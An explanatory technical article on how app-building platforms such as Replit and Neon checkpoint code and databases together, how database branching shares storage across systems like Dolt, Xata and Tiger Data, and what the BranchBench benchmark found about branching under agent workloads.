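Point-in-time recovery restores a database but not the application's code. An agent on an app-building platform usually changes both in the same session, so restoring only one can leave the app with code that doesn't match its database tables. A checkpoint saves the code and data at the same moment, so a user can return to a version of the app that worked.

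### Why old code fails on a newer schema

Suppose the shop's `orders` table has a column called `total`. The owner asks for several currencies, and the agent renames the column as part of the work:

```
ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN total TO amount;
```

The agent also edits every page that used the old name. The owner dislikes the result and restores yesterday's code from Git, the system in which most software projects keep the history of their files. The old order page then runs this query:

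```
SELECT id, total FROM orders;
```

PostgreSQL returns an error because the table no longer has a column called `total`, so the page fails even though every order is still there. Restoring only the database causes the opposite failure, because the new code queries `amount` in a table that has gone back to `total`. If only the code was restored and the owner asks for currencies again, the agent may repeat its migration on the newer schema, which fails because there is no `total` left to rename.

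Changing a column's meaning but not its name is worse, because nothing fails visibly. Suppose the agent had left the name `total` alone but converted every value from euros to cents. Under the restored code, an order for €49.90 would appear as €4,990, and the shop would save new orders in euros alongside old ones in cents. *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* (Landgraf and Soto, 2025) lists mismatched data, broken queries and failed migrations as sources of later bugs.

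By default, Lovable adds a new column and keeps the old one. This avoids the first error, since restored code can still read `total`, but orders placed after the change may have a value only in `amount`.

### App History as first built on Neon

Replit users could already roll back their code through Git when the company launched App History in May 2025, which let them roll back the database too. According to Soto, App History added an entry to its timeline each time the user or the agent created a checkpoint, for example after finishing a feature or publishing the app.

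Replit did not have to copy the database at each checkpoint, because Neon could rebuild it from the checkpoint's timestamp, typically for up to seven days. When a user clicked "Preview" on a checkpoint from three days earlier, the two companies' systems did the following:

1. Neon created a branch of the database as it stood at the checkpoint's timestamp.
2. Neon started a temporary database server for the branch. The preview connected to this server, so anything the user did there stayed out of the app's real database.
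3. Replit loaded the matching Git commit, a saved version of the project's files, together with the agent's memory from that moment. It then built the code and ran it in a temporary environment.

The user could try the old version before deciding whether to roll back. If they rolled back, Replit promoted the branch to replace the app's current database.

After a rollback, an agent that still remembers renaming `total` to `amount` would probably keep writing code for `amount`. Resetting the agent's memory prevents this but also erases its record of the mistake. A user who rolls back after a destructive migration and repeats the same instruction may get the same migration again, so they have to tell the agent what to avoid.

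A Neon guide updated in November 2026 shows one way to save an agent's state together with its database. The first program prompts an agent to add a user called Charlie and then drop the `users` table. It pauses the agent before the drop, saves a database snapshot and the agent's state, and then approves the command, which deletes the table. A second program restores the snapshot, reloads the saved state, rejects the command and prompts the agent to list the users instead. The agent then lists all three users.

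The demonstration works because the programmer marked `drop_users_table` in advance as needing approval. Most destructive commands look less alarming than that one. An agent that ran an `UPDATE` with a missing condition would pause for a snapshot only if someone had also required one for that command.

The first version of App History had two main weaknesses. Because the database was shared, a rollback discarded visitors' newer data. Rollbacks were also limited to seven days, after which Git still had the code but Replit could no longer rebuild the matching database.

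### Replit's own snapshot engine

Replit has hosted all new development databases on its own infrastructure, Helium, since 4 December 2025, according to its *Development and production databases*. It moves older databases there when their owners next open the app.

That same month, Brewster and Chávez explained in *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* how Replit saves and restores a project's state. The engine works on whole disks, whatever they contain. Replit cuts each disk into 16 MiB chunks, keeps them in Google's cloud storage, and never alters a chunk after storing it. A manifest, a list of pointers, records which chunk belongs at each position on the disk.

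A disk of 1 GiB, for example, has 64 chunks and a manifest with 64 pointers. Suppose the agent changes an order whose data lies in the twelfth chunk. The engine stores a new chunk containing the change and redirects the twelfth pointer to it, while the old chunk stays where it was. Saving and restoring then take very little work:

- To make a checkpoint, Replit copies the manifest. The copy still points to all the chunks that made up the disk at that moment.
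- To restore the checkpoint, Replit replaces the current manifest with the saved one.

The standard storage limit for a development database is 20 GB, and a database of that size needs roughly 1,200 pointers. Copying the pointers is far faster than copying the data, so Replit can make checkpoints often.

Because the disk does the versioning, Replit can run unmodified PostgreSQL on it. If a checkpoint happens halfway through a write, the restored disk is in the same state as one from a server that lost power. PostgreSQL then repairs its files from the write-ahead log, as it would after any crash. Tiger Data, a database company, took the same approach in a similar system, and points out that systems other than databases can also use storage that can be copied this way.

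Saving code and data together is useful because an agent changes much more than the database. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes an agent debugging a broken web application. Within a few steps, the agent has copied the code and installed software, so restoring the database alone would undo only part of its work. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes the files, the database, installed packages, runtime settings, the conversation with the agent and the agent's memory.

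Replit also keeps an append-only copy of each project's Git history, from which commits can't be removed. An agent that can run commands can rewrite or delete the Git history in its own workspace, but the code for earlier checkpoints should survive in the append-only copy.

Because of the move away from Neon, users can now restore a development database only to a checkpoint, rather than to any moment in the restore window as before. The agent creates checkpoints after it completes a feature or tests a stable version, and before it tries to fix a critical fault. If it works for an hour without creating one and then empties a table, the user loses an hour of changes to that table. This would hardly matter if the table held invented customers, which the agent can generate again, but it would matter if the user had spent the hour typing in a real product catalogue.

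Users who roll back too far can "roll forward" to a later checkpoint, which they can't do after restoring a production database. Once they make new changes after a rollback, the later checkpoints move to a separate line of history.

Replit has also changed what a rollback includes. As of August 2026, its documentation said that a rollback did not change the database unless the user selected "Database" under "Additional rollback options". Anyone who overlooked that option could end up with old code on a newer schema, the problem that App History was supposed to solve. By November, according to Replit's *Data recovery*, a rollback restored the files, the development database and the agent's memory together, and the confirmation screen listed all three. This default is much better for people unfamiliar with database schemas.

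### Building checkpoints from Neon's snapshots

A platform without its own storage engine can build checkpoints from Neon's snapshots, which programs have been able to create since September 2025. Landgraf and Soto demonstrate this with a small contacts app that an agent extends prompt by prompt. The first working version stores basic contacts, the second adds each person's role and company, and the third adds tags. After every change, the platform takes a snapshot and records its ID with the matching version of the app.

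The platform keeps these records in a separate database. If they were in the contacts app's own database, going back to the first version would also erase the records of the second and third, and the user could not return to those versions.

Neon recommends snapshots over branches for checkpoints. Every new branch has its own connection string, so the platform would have to reconfigure the app each time the user switched versions. Neon also can't delete a branch that has child branches.

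To restore a version, the platform sends Neon the snapshot's ID, sets `finalize_restore` to `true` and gives the ID of the branch to replace. According to Neon's *Database versioning with snapshots*, the restore then proceeds in four steps:

1. Neon creates a new branch from the snapshot, with a new ID.
2. It moves the database server and its connection string from the current branch to the new one.
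3. It copies the current branch's settings, including its name, to the new branch.
4. It adds "(old)" to the name of the previous branch, which keeps the data from before the restore but no longer has a server.

The app keeps the same connection string, which now connects to the restored data. The previous data is still in `production (old)` if the restore was a mistake. If the platform instead leaves `finalize_restore` at its default of `false`, Neon creates the new branch with its own connection string and leaves the current branch in place, so the user can preview the old version first.

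Neon's guide applies this procedure to the production database, so once an app has real users, going back to an earlier version just to compare designs discards their newer data, as any in-place restore does.

For older mistakes, Neon's guide to replaying an agent's work recommends restoring the snapshot to a separate branch instead. In its example, an agent put a batch of financial transactions in the wrong categories ten days earlier. Neon advises loading the agent's saved state from that day, correcting its instructions and running the task again on the branch. A script then copies only the corrected transactions into the live database. Someone still has to write the script and check that later activity hasn't changed the same transactions.

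### What goes wrong when an app connects too early

Neon replies to a restore request before the restore is finished. The reply lists the operations involved, and the platform has to keep checking their status until they have all ended. An app that tries to connect before then will either fail or reach the database as it was before the restore.

A failed connection is easier to notice than a connection to the wrong branch. Suppose the platform is undoing the shop's renamed column and starts the old code too soon. The code reaches the old branch, where the column is still called `amount`, and the order page breaks. If the owner asks an agent to investigate, it may conclude that the restore didn't work and change the column by hand in a database that Neon is about to disconnect.

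If the two versions have the same schema, there may be no error. A customer could place an order that the shop saves in the old branch, and the order would disappear from the shop a moment later, when the server moved off that branch. The order would remain in `production (old)` until somebody deleted that branch. Neon recommends deleting it after checking the restore, to save storage costs.

Neon's sample code waits for the operations to end, but it continues even if one was cancelled. A platform that copies this code should check that the restored data is what it expected before letting the app connect. Even a successful restore drops open connections, usually for milliseconds and occasionally for up to a second, so the app needs to retry failed queries.

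After a restore, the live branch has a new ID, and its previous ID belongs to the "(old)" branch. Neon warns that if the platform leaves out `target_branch_id` on a second restore, Neon may restore the snapshot over the "(old)" branch. The live database would then stay damaged, even though the platform had requested the right snapshot. Landgraf and Soto's program avoids this by looking up the ID of the branch called "production" just before each restore.

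### Snapshot limits and costs

In May 2026, Neon raised the limit on manual snapshots from 10 to 100 per project on paid plans. The Free plan allows one. Snapshots that a program creates on request count as manual, so this limit caps how many checkpoints a platform can offer. If an owner sends the agent 20 prompts a day and the platform takes a snapshot after each, it reaches a limit of 10 in half a day and a limit of 100 in five days. The platform then has to delete older checkpoints or ask Neon for a higher limit.

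Scheduled snapshots don't count towards the limit, but Neon takes them at set hours, so they can't be used to capture the database just before a particular migration. They also last at most 35 days, whereas manual snapshots stay until someone deletes them, unless the platform sets an expiry date. Neon can't recover a deleted snapshot.

Neon began charging for snapshot storage in May 2026, at $0.09 per GB a month. A new snapshot refers to data Neon already holds, but Neon bills each manual snapshot at the database's full size. For scheduled snapshots, it charges the full size for the first and only the changes for later ones. For a new app with a 50 MB database, 100 manual snapshots cost about 45 cents a month. For a shop with a 20 GB database, they cost $180, even if each prompt changed only a few rows. A platform with larger databases therefore has a reason to take fewer manual snapshots,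 perhaps only before schema changes, and to accept losing more work when it restores one.

### What a Replit checkpoint leaves out

Rolling back to a checkpoint on Replit never changes the production database. A shop's owner can therefore try out designs and roll them back without losing customers' orders, but can't use a checkpoint to repair live data. To return the published shop to an earlier moment, the owner has to restore the production database to that time, roll the project back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

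A restored production database matches the checkpoint that was live at the chosen time, which may not be the most recent one before it. Suppose the owner published the shop on Monday, and the agent created three more checkpoints on Tuesday that the owner didn't publish. If the owner restores production to Tuesday afternoon, the matching checkpoint is Monday's, because the live shop was still running Monday's code and schema.

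The live shop can also break during a rollback. Until the owner publishes again after the database restore, the newer code runs on the older schema. If the agent had renamed `total` after the checkpoint, the order page would fail for customers during that gap. An owner who expects this can take the shop offline first.

Rolling back only the development side creates a different risk. Suppose the agent adds a `gift_note` column, the owner publishes it, and customers write notes for a week. The owner then rolls the project back to a checkpoint from before the column existed and publishes that version. The development database no longer has `gift_note`, so matching production to it means deleting the column and every note in it. Replit warns the owner before deleting them, but the owner has to realise that the warning refers to real customers' messages.

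A checkpoint also can't restore anything that Replit doesn't store, such as a connected database rented from another company. Replit advises users to consider the effect on external services before they roll back, because the app's records may no longer match those services afterwards. For example, if the agent tests a refund through a live payment account and the owner then rolls back, the app loses its record of the refund, but the customer still has the money. The app could then pay that customer again the next time it checks for unpaid refunds.

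## How a database branch shares storage with its parent

When Neon created a branch for a preview in Replit's first App History, the branch shared most of its data with the current database instead of duplicating it. This sharing makes it practical to give an agent a realistic copy to experiment on and throw away. It also makes the copy and the original depend on the same stored data.

### What counts as a branch

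*BranchBench* defines a branch as a named, isolated database state that users can change independently of its parent state. The system must also share as much unchanged data between branches as it can.

Suppose an agent makes a branch called `loyalty-test` from the shop's database at noon. The branch starts with every customer and order the shop had then, but an order placed in the shop at 12:05 never appears in it. Because the branch has a name and persists, the agent can disconnect and return to its work the next day.

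A transaction also hides its changes from other users until it commits, but it belongs to a single connection. If that connection drops, PostgreSQL undoes the changes. The agent also could not test the shop's web pages with its changes, because the web app opens its own connections. If the agent adds a column inside a transaction, PostgreSQL locks the table, and customers' requests for it have to wait until the transaction ends.

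PostgreSQL also offers savepoints, markers inside a transaction that a user can return to without cancelling the whole transaction. The agent could set a savepoint, try a loyalty scheme with three tiers, go back, and try one with five. But going back erases the three-tier version, so the agent can't compare the two side by side. In *BranchBench*, transactions and savepoints were enough for only two of the five kinds of work tested, both of which involve discarding each attempt as soon as it is evaluated.

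A full copy has none of these problems. It lasts, the web app can connect to it, and several can exist at once. However, ten copies of a 100 GB database take up another terabyte, and making each one means waiting for 100 GB to copy. Soto argues that a full copy shouldn't be called a branch. Neon has a commercial interest in that view, but the definition in *BranchBench* also excludes full copies. The distinction hardly matters for a new app with a 50 MB database, since ten full copies would take up only 500 MB.

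### Neon: rebuilding pages from the log

PostgreSQL stores its tables in 8 kB pages, each of which usually holds many rows. An ordinary server eventually overwrites the old version of a page on disk with the new one, but Neon never overwrites data. Linnakangas (2023), in *Deep dive into Neon storage engine*, describes the two kinds of file that Neon keeps instead. One kind contains images, which are whole pages as they stood at one position in the write-ahead log, and the other contains the log records of later changes. To read a page as of a given position, Neon finds the latest image from before that position and applies the later records up to that position.

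Creating a branch then requires almost no new data. Dange, Dragus and colleagues (2026) report in *Lakebase* that the system records the parent database and the log position where the branch begins. (Neon and Databricks' Lakebase run the same database on the same infrastructure.) The branch leaves out any transaction that was still open at that position, as PostgreSQL would after a crash. The position must lie within the parent's restore window, because the system must be able to rebuild every page as of that position.

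From then on, the parent and the branch each have their own log. Suppose the page with customer 1007's details has this history:

| Log position | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | parent | Neon saved an image of the page |
| 950 | parent | the customer changed their email address |
| 1000 | parent | an agent created the branch |
| 1050 | branch | the agent changed the customer's postal address |
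| 1100 | parent | the customer changed their phone number |

When the agent reads this page in the branch, Neon starts with the image from position 900, then applies the new email address from the parent and the new postal address from the branch. It leaves out the new phone number because that change entered the parent's log after the branch began. If the agent had changed nothing on the page, Neon would have built it entirely from the parent's files.

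When branches are nested several levels deep, Neon may have to search several ancestors for a page, which slows reading. Dange and colleagues therefore recommend detaching a branch that will become the production database. Detaching takes effect at once, and the system copies the ancestors' data to the branch in the background.

Neon deletes images and log records older than the restore window unless a branch still needs them, so a forgotten branch can keep old data in storage long after its parent no longer needs it. History takes up a lot of space even without branches. Across the databases that Databricks runs, Dange and colleagues measured storage at about seven times the size of the current data, and say that the history kept for restores usually accounts for most of it. Neon bills a child branch only for its changes or the full size of its data, whichever is smaller.

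### Xata, Tiger Data and DBLab: copying blocks beneath PostgreSQL

Neon had to replace the part of PostgreSQL that reads and writes files. Other companies leave PostgreSQL unchanged and share storage at the disk level, as Replit did with its chunks and manifests. A disk stores data as numbered blocks, not as tables or rows.

Xata, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, keeps an index of blocks much like Replit's manifest and creates a branch by copying only this index. When the parent or the branch first changes a block they share, the storage system makes a separate copy of it. If the shop changes block 3 and the agent changes block 6, each of those blocks has two versions, and the two databases still share all the others. To read a block, a database only has to look it up in its own index.

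A branch can take up more space even while nobody is using it, because the storage keeps the old version of any shared block that the parent overwrites. If a shop's database overwrites a different 1 GB of blocks every day, a week-old branch may be keeping 7 GB of old blocks that the shop no longer needs. The storage can free a block only when no branch or snapshot refers to it, so deleting a branch frees only the blocks that it alone was using.

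Xata built its newer storage system on ZFS, established storage software that can make snapshots and writable clones of a disk. Golubenco explains in *Inside Xatastor* that Xata's earlier systems were designed for a few very busy disks, but Xata has many disks that are mostly idle. Xata aimed to fit more than 100,000 disks on each storage machine, with idle ones using only storage space.

Tiger Data instead numbers the generations of each disk, as *Fluid Storage* (Freedman and Gichohi, 2025) describes. Suppose the shop's disk is in generation 5 when an agent makes a branch, which Tiger Data calls a fork. The shop's disk moves to generation 6, and the fork starts its own generation 6. Both can still read generations 0 to 5. The system labels each newly written block with its disk's current generation and leaves the earlier version in place. To read a block, it checks the newest generation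 first and works backwards until it finds the block. The records needed for this search add about 0.003% to the size of the data, or 3 MB for a 100 GB database. A background process later removes obsolete versions.

DBLab, an open-source tool that a company can run on its own server, also uses ZFS. Tsechoev's *DBLab 4.0* defines a branch as a named pointer to a read-only snapshot, as in Git. DBLab calls the writable database a "clone", while other providers call it a branch. An agent can work in a clone, save the result as a snapshot with `dblab commit`, and destroy the clone without losing the saved state.

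Tsechoev's cost comparison suggests that tools like DBLab save less by sharing storage than by sharing a server. For ten developers who each need a 1 TiB database, ten full copies on Amazon's RDS service would cost about $8,480 a month, compared with roughly $800 with DBLab. Sharing storage accounts for about $1,100 of the difference. The rest comes from running all ten databases on one server, where they have to share its processors and memory.

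PostgreSQL 18 can do something similar without a separate product. When an administrator sets `file_copy_method` to `clone` and copies a database file by file, PostgreSQL uses the file system to create new files that share the old ones' blocks. This works only on certain file systems, such as XFS and Btrfs, and only within one PostgreSQL server. The administrator also has to disconnect everyone from the original database during the cloning. This is a minor problem for a test database, but a shop would have to close briefly every time an agent created a branch.

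### Dolt: identifying data by its contents

Dolt, made by DoltHub, is a database with version control modelled on Git. It divides tables into chunks and computes a hash of each one, a short code that, for practical purposes, is the same for two chunks only if their contents are identical. Dolt arranges the chunks in a tree. The chunks at the bottom hold rows, and each chunk above them lists the hashes of the chunks below it, up to a single root. The root's hash therefore depends on every row in the table.

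A new branch is a name that points to the root of an existing version. If the agent changes one customer's address on the branch, the chunk with that row gets a new hash. The chunk above it stores that hash, so its own hash changes too, and so on up to the root. Dolt writes new versions of the chunks along this path, and the branch shares all the others with its parent. To read a row, Dolt starts at the branch's root and follows the tree down.

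This design can share data that Neon and the block-based systems would store twice. If two agents independently load the same price list into two branches, they can produce identical chunks, which Dolt can store once. In *BranchBench*'s simulated software project, agents added columns and filled them in. Neon used 4.0 GB of extra storage and Dolt used 93 MB, although Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps. Sharing identical chunks might partly explain the difference.

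The result was reversed when agents cleaned data: Dolt used 94 MB and Neon used under 5 MB. The agents added columns with a default value of "false", which PostgreSQL records once for the whole table but Dolt writes into every row. These figures are a rough guide, because Neon updates its storage statistics once an hour and the two systems did different amounts of work.

Dolt accumulates unused chunks when someone abandons changes without committing them, or deletes a branch whose chunks appear nowhere else. (A Dolt commit saves a version in the history, as in Git, and is separate from committing a transaction.) To remove the unused chunks, Dolt walks through the trees still in use, copies every chunk it finds to a new file and deletes the old file, as DoltHub's *Introducing Incremental Garbage Collection* (2026) explains. Users can keep working while this happens.

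Dolt is designed on the assumption that users will want to keep anything they have committed. It moves committed chunks to a separate file, which later automatic clean-ups skip. Deleting an agent's failed branch may therefore free no space if the agent had committed its work. In the *BranchBench* test that deleted every branch after use, Dolt still held 64 MB at the end.

### Why block size matters

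The designs also differ in the smallest piece of data they can copy, which can change the storage a branch needs by a factor of a thousand. Suppose the shop's database has grown to 100 GB, and an agent working in a branch corrects the addresses of 10,000 customers who signed up over many years. Their rows are on 10,000 different pages, scattered at random across the database.

The calculation below assumes that each corrected row stays on its page and that the agent changes nothing else. Real figures would be somewhat higher, because PostgreSQL writes a new version of a row on each update, sometimes on another page, and may also have to update indexes. The calculation also assumes that the storage copies a whole piece if any part of it changes, and does so only once, however many changes fall inside it.

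| Smallest piece the storage copies | New data for the branch |
|---|---|
| 4 kB block, two to a page | about 80 MB |
| 8 kB page | about 80 MB |
| 64 kB block | about 650 MB |
| 16 MiB chunk | about 80 GB |

With page-level sharing, the branch stores 10,000 pages of 8 kB, or about 80 MB. With 16 MiB chunks, the whole database has only about 6,000 chunks. Some contain several changed pages and others contain none. The chance that all 10,000 changes miss a particular chunk is (1 − 1/6,000)^10,000, or about 19%. The agent has therefore changed about 81% of the chunks, and the branch must store about 4,900 new ones, or roughly 80 GB. This is nearly as large as a full copy, although the agent changed fewer than one page in a thousand.

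The branch needs most of this storage only because the pages are scattered. If the 10,000 pages had been adjacent, as they might be if they held last week's orders, they would have fitted into five or six chunks, and the branch would have stored at most about 100 MB.

Neon can store less than 80 MB at first, because the log record for a new address is usually much shorter than a page. Later, it also saves images of whole pages to speed up reading. Dolt would write a new chunk for almost every change, plus new versions of the chunks above these in the tree.

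Replit stores data in 16 MiB chunks. Freedman (2025), in *Lessons from Replit and Tiger Data on Storage for Agentic Experimentation*, notes that changing 4 kB can force Replit to write a whole chunk to Google's cloud storage, whereas Tiger Data stores each 4 kB block separately. Freedman works for Tiger Data but also acknowledges advantages of Replit's design. Cloud storage costs much less per gigabyte than fast disks, and using it spared Replit from building its own storage system. Large chunks also work well for files that rarely change or mostly grow at the end.

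The 80 GB in the example is probably too high for Replit. Its disks use Btrfs, a file system that normally writes changed data to a new location, so scattered changes may end up side by side in a few chunks. Its development databases are also small. A 50 MB database fits into about three chunks, and rewriting all of them takes very little extra storage. Large chunks would work much worse for branching a big production database.

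### Which designs can show what changed

Before anyone keeps an agent's work, they need to know what it changed. To find the changes, Dolt compares the root hashes of two branches and, if they differ, the hashes one level down. Wherever two hashes match, it skips everything below them. DoltHub's *Prolly Trees* explains that the time this takes depends on the size of the difference, not the size of the database. For the 10,000 corrected addresses, Dolt would examine the chunks that contain them and skip nearly all the rest of the 100 GB.

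Storage that works with blocks can't identify which rows changed, because it tracks changes to blocks, not rows. PostgreSQL also rewrites blocks during routine clean-up, when nobody has changed any data. Dange and colleagues mention that Neon's storage can list the pages that changed between two log positions. This narrows the search, but a program would still have to read those pages and compare the rows.

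*BranchBench* states in its text that only Dolt fully supports comparing and merging branches, but its feature table also lists Xata and Tiger Data as supporting merging, and Xata as partly supporting comparison. Xata's documentation, however, says that users cannot merge branches and must apply the same migration to each one.

Tiger Data is less clear about whether a fork can be merged. Tiger Data's *Fork services* suggests that a user can "merge it back" after testing a fork, but Freedman and Gichohi describe the choice as promoting one fork to be the new main database or merging the code changes. Neither option combines the rows of two databases. Dange and colleagues say that Lakebase can't merge branches, because the application often has to decide which of two conflicting changes to keep.

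Most providers offer a comparison of structure. Neon's *Schema diff* lets users compare the tables and columns of any two branches, or of one branch at two moments. It would reveal a dropped column, but not that an agent had marked every order as shipped, because that change doesn't alter the schema. Neon also has a ready-made screen called BranchDiff that can display changed rows, but a program has to find those rows first.

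According to Netlify's *Data changes*, Netlify finds a branch's changes by taking a temporary snapshot of the production database and comparing its tables with the branch's. It then lists the rows that the branch has added or modified. This can take several minutes, and Netlify won't compare a branch with more than 20 tables or about 50,000 rows. The list also leaves out rows that exist only in production, so if an agent had deleted 500 customers from the branch, they wouldn't appear.

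The comparison can also show two new rows as one changed row. Suppose the last order before the branch began was number 5000. The agent adds a test order to the branch, then a real customer places an order in the shop, and both orders get number 5001. Because their details differ, Netlify lists order 5001 as modified. Anyone who accepted that change would overwrite the customer's order with the test order. Netlify warns about this and recommends long random identifiers instead of consecutive numbers. A three-way comparison, which Dolt's design supports, also uses the version from which both sides started. That version has no order 5001, so the comparison could identify the two orders as separate additions.

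### Why a branch is not a backup

A branch can help recover data deleted from its parent. If an agent empties the live `orders` table at 14:00, a branch from 13:00 still contains the orders, because the storage keeps the old data for as long as the branch uses it. The owner can copy those rows back, but the branch has no orders added to the parent after 13:00. Unlike a snapshot, the branch is also writable, so an agent that can connect to it can empty its `orders` table too.

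The greater weakness is that a branch and its parent share most of their stored data, so ten branches of the shop's database would not hold ten separate copies of its customer records. With page-level sharing, more than 99.9% of the 100 GB branch in the example is still its parent's pages. If a storage fault destroyed one of those pages, the parent and every branch that used the page would lose it.

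Linnakangas writes that Neon makes traditional backups unnecessary because it treats old and current data alike and keeps all of it in cloud storage. Neon's *The lakebase architecture* calls this storage "the last line of defense" and says it survives even large-scale failures. Services such as Amazon's S3 keep copies in several data centres, which protects well against broken hardware. But a branch shares this storage with its parent, and someone with enough authority to delete the whole project can delete both at once.

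Golubenco explains that Xata's storage layer relies on the built-in redundancy of the cloud provider's disks instead of keeping its own duplicates, and recommends that production databases also have at least one replica on a second server. A replica keeps an app running when a server fails, but it doesn't protect against a mistaken `DROP TABLE`, which it copies like any other change. Xata also keeps every child branch in the same region as its parent, so a regional outage would probably make both unavailable.

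DBLab is a partial exception because it copies the production data and creates clones from that copy. The clones would survive the loss of the production server, but they all depend on the one DBLab machine and are only as recent as its last update from production.

Tiger Data relies on backups and the write-ahead log for recovery, not on forks. Freedman and Gichohi write that it keeps both in Amazon's S3, separately from the storage that the forks share. If the shared storage failed, Tiger Data would create new disks and rebuild the databases from S3. The backups therefore have to hold a second full copy of the data, which a fork avoids making.

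## Giving each agent its own branch

A branch gives an agent a place to make mistakes, although it can't replace a backup. If the agent ruins its branch, the platform can delete the branch and make another.

### One task from start to finish

*BranchBench* describes an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a customer database. The shop's owner might ask for customers to be grouped into gold, silver and bronze tiers by how much they have spent. The platform then creates a branch, B1, and gives the agent the branch's connection string. On Neon, this string contains a user name, a password and the database name, and connects to a server that handles only that branch. The agent never receives the production database's string. The platform should also check that the branch's password doesn't work on production, because a branch begins as a copy of its parent and may include the parent's accounts.

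The agent then makes two more branches as it works:

| Branch | Made from | What the agent does there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | the shop's database | adds an empty `tier` column | starting point for both attempts |
| B2 | B1 | fills in the tiers | almost everyone is bronze, so the agent abandons it |
| B3 | B1 | fills in the tiers with lower thresholds | the tests pass |

The agent finds the fault in B2 by counting the customers in each tier:

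```
SELECT tier, COUNT(*) FROM customers GROUP BY tier;
```

Because B1 still has the empty column, the agent can redo the tiers without repeating the schema change or undoing thousands of updates. Once B3 passes its tests, someone applies its changes to the live database, and the platform deletes the branches.

An agent can also reset a branch to its parent's state using `reset_from_parent`, a tool that Neon's connector for agents has included since September 2025. But an agent that creates and resets branches itself needs access to Neon's management functions, and that access may extend to other branches. A platform that wants to confine the agent to one branch should create, reset and delete branches for the agent.

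Dolt handles access differently because it keeps all branches in one database server. According to DoltHub (2026), users manage branches with SQL commands and can set permissions for each one. An administrator can therefore let an agent write to its own branch but not to the main one. Unlike on Neon, the agent connects to the same server that holds the main branch, so a mistake in the permissions would directly expose the main branch.

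In June 2026, Neon (2026) introduced short-lived branches for sessions in Eve, a framework from the company Vercel for running agents. Some tasks take days, and a session can pause until a person approves the next step, so its branch has to remain available during the pause.

### What goes wrong in a shared development database

A single development database works well for one agent. Suppose three agents use the shop's development database at once. One renames `total` to `amount`, which causes an error for a second agent testing the order page. The second agent may add `total` back, which breaks the first agent's code. The third agent empties `orders` so its own tests start clean, and the order page has nothing to display.

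No customer is affected, but the agents spend their time on faults that other agents caused. The rename is also hard to undo, because rolling back the database discards all three agents' work. With separate branches, the platform can discard one agent's work and keep the rest.

*Zeta-Lite* (2026), which presents a small database for agents that run in a web browser, lists three options for working without branches. The agent can save the whole database and restore it after a failure, which takes more resources as the database grows. It can copy the rows it needs into a scratch table, but it then has to reconcile them by hand, and this doesn't cover schema changes. The application can also keep its own log of how to undo each change, which amounts to building a second database inside the first.

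Coding agents already work on separate copies of a program's files. DoltHub's *Agents Need Clones* (2025) argues that they should also work on separate copies of its data, though DoltHub sells a database that lets them do this.

Separate branches also hide conflicts. If two agents add a `tier` column to the same table in a shared database, the second command fails and the second agent learns that the column exists. On separate branches, both commands succeed. One agent might use `tier` for loyalty and the other for delivery speed, and nobody would find out until they tried to combine the branches.

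### How often agents branch and roll back

Liu and colleagues report that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks, which implies about two and a half times as many rollbacks per branch. Agents may fail more often, or they may be quicker to abandon an attempt that a person would try to repair.

The figures come from a single sentence, with no dates or method. It isn't clear whether they compare totals or averages per agent and per person, or what counts as a rollback. Matei Zaharia, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote the Lakebase paper from Databricks, which owns Neon.

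Databricks later reported that agents created 97% of Neon's new branches by October 2025, or about 32 for each one created by a person. This is compatible with the earlier figure. If that figure also compares totals, agents' share was then about 95%.

Dange and colleagues give newer figures from Databricks' own service, Lakebase. In 2026, it created and managed more than 10 million databases a day, and agents created roughly four times as many databases as people did. Many database servers were active for less than ten seconds. Some databases had chains of branches more than 500 deep, because each new version started from the one before.

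All these numbers come from companies that sell branching, and they measure activity rather than benefit to users. A platform that automatically makes a branch for every prompt could produce very high figures even if its users never returned to any of those branches.

### What BranchBench tested

*BranchBench*, which researchers at Columbia University published in April 2026, measures whether databases can keep up with agents that branch heavily. It uses no AI model. In each step, a script creates a branch, changes its schema or data, runs queries to evaluate the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. Several copies of the script, called workers, run steps at the same time on a synthetic database of warehouses, customers and orders.

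Five workloads combine these steps in different ways:

- In software development, five workers add features such as the loyalty tiers, and each makes 20 branches.
- In failure reproduction, one worker looks for the past change that caused a fault. If there are 1,000 candidates, it replays the first 500 on a branch and checks for the fault, then keeps halving the range. This takes about ten branches.
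- In data cleaning, ten workers try different corrections for bad records, such as replacing missing balances with zero or deleting the rows.
- In tree search, ten workers plan which warehouse should fulfil each order. Every choice gets its own branch, and later choices branch from the promising ones, up to 25 levels deep.
- In simulation, 1,000 workers each make one branch and play through a possible run of future orders.

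The researchers ran the workloads in March 2026 on six systems: Neon, Dolt, Xata, Tiger Data, PostgreSQL 18's file cloning, and ordinary PostgreSQL transactions with savepoints. For Dolt they used Doltgres, the version compatible with PostgreSQL. Each workload had two hours to finish, and no system completed all five. Neon and Dolt got far enough for a detailed comparison:

| Workload | Steps | Completed by Neon | Completed by Dolt |
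|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | all |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | all | all |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | all |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | unknown |

Dolt's simulation result is unknown because its reads became so slow that it didn't shut down properly when the time ran out. Tiger Data completed failure reproduction but only 16 of the 200 data-cleaning steps, and undocumented request limits stopped its other runs. Xata completed nothing, partly because the company disabled the researchers' access during the tests. The Tiger Data and Xata results are weak evidence of how either database performs once a branch exists.

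PostgreSQL's transactions and its file cloning both completed the simulation, in which every branch is disposable, but Neon and Dolt did not. Neither PostgreSQL method could run the three workloads that keep branches for later.

### Why Neon and Dolt stalled

Neon stalled because it allowed only 20 live branches at once. The researchers hit this limit even on Neon's most expensive plan. Each live branch has its own running server, and branches whose servers have shut down don't count toward the limit. The limit dates from March 2023, and Neon (2024) describes it as a default that protects customers from unintended usage.

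This makes it hard to treat Neon's low scores as a measure of speed. When Neon refused a new branch, the script recorded a failed step and moved on. A platform that waited for idle servers to shut down might have completed more steps, though more slowly. Neon's documentation describes the limit as soft, and Neon's *More projects on the Free plan* (2025) advertises "flexible resource limits" to agent platforms on a special plan. It gives no number, so a platform that needs hundreds of live branches would have to ask Neon about the limit.

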